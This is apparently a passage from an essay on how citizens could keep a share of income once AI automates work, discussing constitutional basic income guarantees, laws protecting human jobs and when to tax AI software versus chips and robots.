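A universal basic income can be funded from government revenue, so the state doesn't need a stock of capital to provide one. Paying $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or a tenth of GDP. Growiec and colleagues point out that no country has permanently introduced a universal basic income. They add that an equal payment leaves the gap between any two incomes the same, so its effect on inequality depends on who pays for it. Funding it with a tax on capital would narrow the gap.

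Whoever controls the budget can cut a basic income, as Alaska cut its dividend. Writing the income into the constitution would make cutting it harder, and courts have sometimes enforced such rights when money was very short. Latvia cut pensions by 10% in 2009, when its economy was collapsing and it was borrowing from international lenders. Its Constitutional Court ruled a few months later that the cut violated the right to social security, and ordered the government to repay the money. Latvia's officials obeyed the court, but a government that no longer needed its officials could more easily ignore a court's ruling.

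A constitution also has to specify how the payment grows. A fixed sum would buy less each year. A payment linked to prices would keep its buying power but shrink relative to a fast-growing economy. Growiec and colleagues favour linking it to income from capital, which they expect to eventually make up nearly all income. The payment would then fall when profits fell, so people would need savings or a reserve fund to get through bad years.

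Voters may not want to make such a promise. In 2016, 77% of Swiss voters rejected adding a basic income to the constitution. Alaskan politicians have repeatedly proposed protecting the dividend in the state constitution, but this would need approval from two-thirds of each house of the legislature before voters could decide.

### Keeping human work valuable

All of these arrangements are meant to replace lost leverage with a legal claim. Drago and Laine argue in The Intelligence Curse that preserving the leverage itself would be safer, by developing technology that keeps people economically useful. They borrow an idea from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, that people can choose which of the possible technologies to build. For example, a developer could build AI that helps a nurse diagnose patients before building a robot that replaces her. Drago and Laine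 want ordinary people to be able to earn money and compete with established companies even after AI can match human abilities.

The best objection to Drago and Laine comes from their own view that competition wins in the long run. If a hospital without nurses became cheaper and better, better tools for nurses wouldn't save their jobs for long. Drago and Laine reply that the technology people build affects what competition rewards. They also expect AI to replace workers before it gives societies better ways to cooperate, so even a delay would be useful. But a delay doesn't solve the problem if AI eventually does everything better than people.

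Governments can also protect jobs by law. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, so stations still employ attendants to do it. The ban has lasted partly because petrol stations, unlike most employers, can't lose customers to foreign competitors. If a machine could do a clerk's job for 5,000 a year and the clerk costs 40,000, the other 35,000 is in effect a transfer, which legislators could end by repealing the law. Growiec and colleagues find that using capital tax revenue to subsidise work reduces inequality less than dividing it equally among everyone.

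The case for a law requiring human workers is stronger for soldiers, judges and tax officials, because people can refuse an illegal order. Keeping people in these posts even when machines were cheaper would cost much less than protecting every job, and a government that wanted to repeal the law would still need many of them to cooperate. They would have to be numerous, though, since a ruler can buy the loyalty of a small group. Other countries might also gain a military advantage by automating their armies.

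### Acting before anyone knows what to tax

Citizens can bargain best while governments and companies still need them, which is a reason to act early. But a government that acts now may tax the wrong thing. Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing chips and robots in the near future, which they compare to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They would instead tax the AI services that people buy. In Growiec and colleagues' model, a government later needs roughly the opposite policy. The invented figures below show why.

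| | Today | After full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Income from AI software | 4 | 10 |
| Income from chips and robots | 4 | 900 |
| 20% tax on software income, as a share of output | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 20% tax on chip and robot income, as a share of output | 0.8% | 18% |

Locking in the software tax by law would leave the government with almost no revenue in the second column. Locking in the other tax would eventually raise plenty of money, but might slow the investment that produces the growth. Korinek and Lockwood therefore advise governments to avoid commitments that would prevent them from adapting. But that flexibility would also let a government stop sharing the revenue.

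One option is to fix how much citizens receive and leave the choice of tax open. A constitution could promise them a fixed percentage of national income and let each legislature decide how to raise it. Owning shares through a fund works similarly, because a company's owners benefit whether it earns money from software, chips or something not yet invented. But the fund could buy shares in the wrong companies. A fund that bought the leading internet companies in 1999 would have owned AOL and Yahoo but not Facebook, which didn't exist yet. An annual levy on every large company would avoid this problem better than a single gift from today's AI developers.

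Growiec and colleagues describe another proposal, in which governments limit the total number of chips and robots, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would pay before they built anything, so they would find it harder to hide the income later. But countries would have to agree on a limit and watch each other closely, and the plan would restrict investment from the start.

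A legislature could also pass a tax now that takes effect only once AI has changed the economy. Irwin and colleagues suggest waiting until AI profits reach transformative levels, partly to address the concern that a token tax would discourage innovation. A similar law could raise the tax on capital by one percentage point each time labour's share of income fell by one point. Companies that expect people to keep their jobs would have little reason to oppose it. But investors who expect the tax to rise might move their money out first, and owners would have years to lobby over how labour's share is measured. Alaska followed its formula until the payments became expensive, and this kind of tax would become expensive for owners at the same time as workers lost the power to defend it.
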